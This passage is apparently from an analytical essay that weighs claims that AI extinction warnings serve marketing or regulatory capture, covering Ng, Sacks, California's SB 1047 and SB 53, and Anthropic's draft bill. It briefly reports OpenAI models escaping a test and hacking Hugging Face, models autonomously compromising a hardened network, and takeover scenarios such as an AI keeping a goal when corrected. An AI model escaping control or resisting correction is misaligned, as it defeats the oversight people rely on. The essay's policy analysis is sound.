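Alexander cites the record of a strategy discussion on 27 October 2013 as evidence of the leaders' earlier views. In it Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and others who were worried about advanced AI. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he had no AI company to promote. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in February 2015, months before its founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

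This is good evidence that commercial interest did not create the belief, but weaker evidence about why executives voice it when they do. Someone who has held an opinion for thirteen years can still time its expression to help a share sale. Altman's statements do seem to have changed with his circumstances. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. A cynic could say that fear of extinction helped him when he needed recruits and donors but became a hindrance once he had customers.

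If warnings were generally good for business, the heads of the largest technology firms should have been issuing them. As of late 2024, most played down the risk, and Elon Musk was the only serving chief who said outright that AI posed an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven, and his company's market value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

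A plan to sell AI by frightening people would have looked foolish to most of the industry, as Alexander argues. Established firms have more to lose from regulation than a start-up that needs attention, though, and companies sometimes run foolish campaigns. His case against deceit is still strong. But he calls all of the hype stories "clearly false", and Seymour and Serazio tell one in which the hype is a side effect of the warnings, which could be true even if the speakers are sincere.

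### Whether warnings sell anything

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, which gives some support to the first step of the marketing argument. But AI could be capable of causing a catastrophe without being good at useful work such as accounting, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone would pay more for the product.

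Serazio reasons that, to investors, the most valuable companies in history must seem to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. This is an inference about what investors think. His study of more than seventy AI commercials suggests that the companies expect usefulness to appeal to consumers more than doom. The main themes were empowerment and efficiency, and the commercials he describes show AI organising book clubs and helping with children's fan letters. Investors may respond to other things, but then the argument is only about investors and no longer includes the step from catastrophe to work emails.

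Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon resigned, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The warnings evidently didn't frighten investors away, but the offering doesn't show that they attracted investors, because the company's revenue growth was a more obvious attraction. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the securities filing that Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

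Economists have a standard way to separate the two explanations, called an event study. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then look for unusual movements on the days when something happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Here *α* is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and *β* is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose that *α* is zero and *β* is 1.5, and that on the day of a prominent warning the market rises 1% and the shares rise 4%. The abnormal return is 2.5%. One such day proves little, because share prices move for many reasons, but consistently positive abnormal returns over many warnings would support the marketing argument, and consistently negative ones would count against it. Anthropic had no public share price until November, so researchers could only have used companies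 like Nvidia or Microsoft, whose prices depend on many other things.

Warnings may also hurt the industry. The technology writer Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone, but he thinks the idea may help strengthen the movement against AI companies. Many of the people who give these warnings also want less AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. If governments agreed, any boost to sales from the warnings could be short-lived.

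### The companies that fear helped to found

A historical version of the charge doesn't depend on customers and is harder to answer. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Musk, an early backer, was telling people that AI could drive humanity extinct. Altman said in June of that year that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies".

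The same reasoning then led to another competitor. At OpenAI, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed that the AI laboratories form a coalition to avert a catastrophic arms race, which might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker, in an account Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman responded by repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and beat its rivals. Amodei led a faction that put safety first, usually lost, and later left to found Anthropic. He had feared a race in 2017, and by 2026 he was running one of the leading companies in it. Seymour thinks the risk itself serves as the justification for building the technology, since people who consider themselves careful conclude that they must build it before someone worse does.

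This charge also avoids an objection that defeats the simpler version. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains the boom in investment better than extinction warnings do. But OpenAI made ChatGPT, and fear of AI helped to create OpenAI. Early warnings could therefore have contributed to the boom even if no investor found them attractive.

How much fear of extinction sped up the AI race depends on what would have happened without it, which can't be tested. Google already owned DeepMind and had strong commercial reasons to build large models, so someone might have released a similar chatbot a little later. Any harm from speeding up the race has to be weighed against whatever the same fear did for safety research, and that harm could easily be larger if the race came forward by several years rather than a few months.

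Even if warnings sped up AI a lot in 2015, that would not show that they do so now. OpenAI was founded partly on the argument that AI is dangerous and so the right people should build it first, which persuaded a small number of wealthy backers and engineers. Coxon told a mass audience that the companies building AI are gambling with everyone's lives, which gives nobody a reason to start another AI company.

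### Whether the warnings exaggerate what AI can do

Vinsel's word implies that the promoters' claims are inflated, and by late 2026 there was good evidence both for and against that. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no AI models, reported tests of two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, doing original security research to do so, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised the network.

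The same GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model that can break into a hardened network can't necessarily be trusted with a research report, so the inference that a model capable of causing a catastrophe must also be good at writing work emails looks weak on technical grounds too.

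Seymour makes a more specific complaint about exaggeration. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may describe it as having goals because that predicts its behaviour, but in his view they go wrong when they treat those goals as real causes that could generate further ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The network test is relevant to part of this argument because the models worked out many of the intermediate steps themselves and compromised the network, whether or not those steps count as goals. But the institute had supplied the objective. The theory of extinction that Seymour attacks also requires a system to acquire a harmful objective that nobody gave it, and to keep that objective when people try to correct it. Neither a break-in carried out on instruction nor a mediocre research report shows whether this will happen.

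## The claim that extinction fears serve regulatory capture

Fear of extinction could make a company richer if it led governments to write rules that the company's rivals couldn't afford to follow. The best-known version of this charge comes from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want open-source competitors. By open source he meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he also called compulsory licences for AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation.

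Business Insider summarised Ng as saying in the interview that Big Tech is "lying about some AI risks". Neither outlet quotes him using the word "lying", and his actual accusation is weaker, because a company can spread fear of a danger it believes in.

Geoffrey Hinton replied on Twitter the same week that Ng was alleging a "big-tech conspiracy", and that his own case didn't fit it because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that the fear doesn't come only from people with shares to protect. It has less bearing on whether some companies exploit the fear, since their lobbyists can quote Hinton even if he doesn't work for them.

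### Ng's wider case

Ng questions the extinction risk itself as well as the motives of people who warn about it. A week after the Center for AI Safety's statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter The Batch, that he respected Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. He promised to talk to people who could see how. By the end of October he had done so, and he reported in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that their arguments were "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and amounted to "it could happen".

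He was more specific in Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which he submitted in late 2023. He broke a takeover by AI into three steps and put a number on each:

- A leading system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: under 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it: under 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: under 1 in 100.

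Multiplying Ng's three numbers gives 1 in 10 million over a century, the same as the ceiling that Price borrowed from aviation. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. Multiplying is valid only if each number assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and a system that can escape notice is also more likely to be able to do great harm. If each step had a 10% chance, the result would be 1 in 1,000. His first number also relied on the claim that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law. That looks less reassuring after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, although they were not trying to kill anyone.

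Ng also told the senators that fear of AI helps nonprofits raise money to fight "the phantoms they conjured", earns individuals speaking fees, and gets large companies rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them. A year later, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* added entrepreneurs courting investors and people hoping to sell compliance services. Ng then wrote that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. That is good advice, and it keeps him from committing the genetic fallacy of dismissing the fears because of who gains from them.

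### From fear to fewer rivals

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. Firms want control over who may enter their market. Stigler's example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Firms also want the state to hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to do with margarine. Ng's complaint about open-weight models concerns this kind of restriction, since the models are a cheap substitute for what the large AI companies sell.

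Applied to AI, the theory requires four things to happen:

1. Fear of extinction persuades lawmakers to act.
2. They require a licence, or something equally demanding, before anyone may train or release a powerful model.
3. Complying costs a small firm about as much as a large one.
4. Small firms give up or never start, and the large ones gain more from their absence than they spent on complying.

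A rule that cost $5 million a year to comply with would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. It would take 0.007% of the revenue of a company that brings in $68 billion, which is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. If the rule reduced competition enough to raise the large company's profit by 0.01% of its revenue, or $6.8 million, the gain would exceed the cost of complying.

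But a licence can also cost a company sales. If waiting for approval held up a tenth of the large company's sales for a month, and customers didn't make those purchases later, it would lose about $570 million, more than 100 times the compliance bill. So a large company may gain from a rule that requires documents but lose heavily from one that lets an official stop a release.

### Rules that exempt small firms

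Lawmakers can prevent the third step in the chain by exempting small developers. California's legislature has passed two bills that did so, neither of which required a licence. SB 1047, passed in 2024, covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered developers who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same computing threshold to define a frontier model. Its main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still publish some information about new models and report serious safety incidents.

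| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of it | Could SB 53's main duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | No |
| $400 million | 1.25% | No |
| $600 million | 0.8% | Yes |
| $68 billion | 0.007% | Yes |

The $5 million is still an invented figure, but the table shows why a rule like SB 53 is a poor way to get rid of start-ups. The same is true of SB 1047, because spending $5 million on compliance would have added at most 5% to the costs of a developer that had spent $100 million on training. The cost of training was already a far bigger barrier to entry.

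Ng accepts that rules should depend on size. He told the Senate that workplace safety law is stricter for large employers than for small ones, and that AI rules should likewise get stricter as a product reaches more people. He objects to measuring size by computing power, which he compares to regulating electric motors by horsepower when the danger depends on whether the motor goes into a blender or a weapon. Elon Musk disagreed in a comment on Ng's interview: "Giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars are the risk". Measuring size by number of users works well for disinformation, which does more damage with a bigger audience, but it would miss a model with a few hundred users if one of them was building a bioweapon.

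Thresholds don't resolve every concern about small firms. Many start-ups build on open-weight models trained by large companies such as Meta. If a rule made Meta liable for what other people did with its models, it might stop releasing them, which would hurt the start-ups even if the rule didn't apply to them. A threshold based on computing operations also covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper, though one based on revenue doesn't have that problem. Exemptions also reduce safety. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, one of his reasons was that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

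### What the companies asked for

The best evidence for Ng's account is Altman's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2023, in which he proposed a federal agency to license AI models above some threshold of capability. But when there was a real bill, SB 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, even though it would have covered his own company, xAI. By May 2025 Altman was warning senators against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

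Anthropic's position on SB 1047 was in between. It asked the legislature for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", in a letter quoted in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. Under this approach, the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of deciding beforehand what precautions they should take. After the legislature softened the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

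This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that large AI companies want strict safety laws in order to drive out small rivals. It better fits the simpler explanation that companies resist rules that bind them. It is also consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation, because SB 1047 exempted the small rivals and so offered large companies little in return for its costs.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, nevertheless made the accusation on 14 October 2025, writing that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with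 the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In his own rebuttal, Dario Amodei pointed to SB 53's $500 million threshold and to the many start-ups that buy Anthropic's products.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sided with Amodei. Kahn conceded that big restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that a market can keep many firms despite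 fixed costs. It offers less reassurance about AI, because the price of computing power already concentrates the industry, as Amodei himself says.

The text of SB 53 supports Amodei on start-ups, but Anthropic could still gain a subtler advantage. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic said that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Such a law requires little change from Anthropic and more from any large competitor that has been less careful. The public could gain too, since it is presumably better off if the careless competitor has to catch up.

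### Capture by weak rules

Ng and Sacks worry that companies will get rules that are too heavy, but researchers who study capture worry at least as much about rules that are too light. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who were mainly concerned about no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and the capture of academic research in 10. These interviews show what informed people suspect, but they don't measure how often it happens. The concern about misplaced emphasis is also compatible with the distraction argument, since a company might prefer regulators to think about distant dangers.

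Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that talk of safety can weaken oversight. When companies offer technical safety measures, such as evaluations of their own models, regulators may settle for voluntary standards that the companies control. If so, a company doesn't need to frighten lawmakers into a licensing scheme, and can instead use the same fear to present itself as the expert who has the problem under control.

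Direct evidence is scarce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for one form of capture, in which companies swamp regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to capture. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes doesn't by itself prove capture. But public comments are the most visible way to influence a rule, and a company that wants something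 unpopular is more likely to ask for it in private.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic released a public framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, along with an essay by Amodei. The framework called for enforcement "with teeth", including a government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the release would bring new accusations that Anthropic was locking in its dominance. On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially among congressional offices.

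The draft gave the government that power only in narrow circumstances, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, set out:

- The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
- It had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
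- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Companies could pay the independent evaluators who checked their models, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.
- Federal law would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

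*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and gave Commerce no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would have required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

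Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that the damage thresholds came from existing California law and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He had compared this power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He promised to rewrite the part about state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction risk seriously, was not persuaded. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he replied that workplace safety officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the company. He wanted officials to be able to take a dangerous model down before arguing the case, because some mistakes with AI would be permanent. He accepted that officials might abuse such a power, but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

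Brian Merchant, who doesn't expect extinction, reached a similar verdict in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026). He called the draft a form of regulatory capture that would require "very, very little" of the company while weakening the political will for anything stronger. He noted that none of that summer's incidents with rogue AI agents would have met its thresholds. But he went too far in writing that the draft would let models kill dozens of people "without penalty". The thresholds limited when the government could block a model, and Cimino said they didn't absolve companies of liability.

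Anthropic may have been protecting itself from officials more than from competitors. In June 2026 the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government had targeted. That is an understandable reason for wanting a judge involved, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators should certify themselves.

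The draft is better evidence of capture than anything Ng or Sacks produced, but of the opposite kind from the one they described. They had feared that a company would use fears of extinction to obtain rules too strict for its rivals. Anthropic's critics accused it of proposing rules too lenient for itself. Mowshowitz's criticism also depends on the danger being real, because a weak power to block models would do no harm if AI posed no risk of catastrophe.

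### The interests of those who oppose regulation

The argument for discounting Anthropic's warnings because it stands to gain applies equally to its opponents. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money when AI start-ups grow quickly. Ng founded AI Fund, which invests in AI companies, and one of his examples of the harm done by fear involved students taking courses designed by a company in the fund's portfolio. Meta had released powerful open-weight models when it fought SB 1047. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose restrictive AI laws.

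Ng is open about some of this, describing himself as strongly in favour of open source. In a later letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he accuses big AI companies of using talk of danger to block open-source competitors, and supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development. Overriding those laws would benefit large AI companies too. If Congress did so without passing a strong law of its own, the result would be close to what Merchant accused Anthropic of seeking.

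Since there are interests on every side, the text of a rule is a better guide to whether it serves regulatory capture than its list of supporters. A reader can check whether the rule exempts small firms, who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether an agency can tighten the standards later, and how quickly a court can act. Flaws in these provisions are a reason to rewrite the rule, but they have no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Similarly, the Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of established airlines did not affect whether planes could crash.
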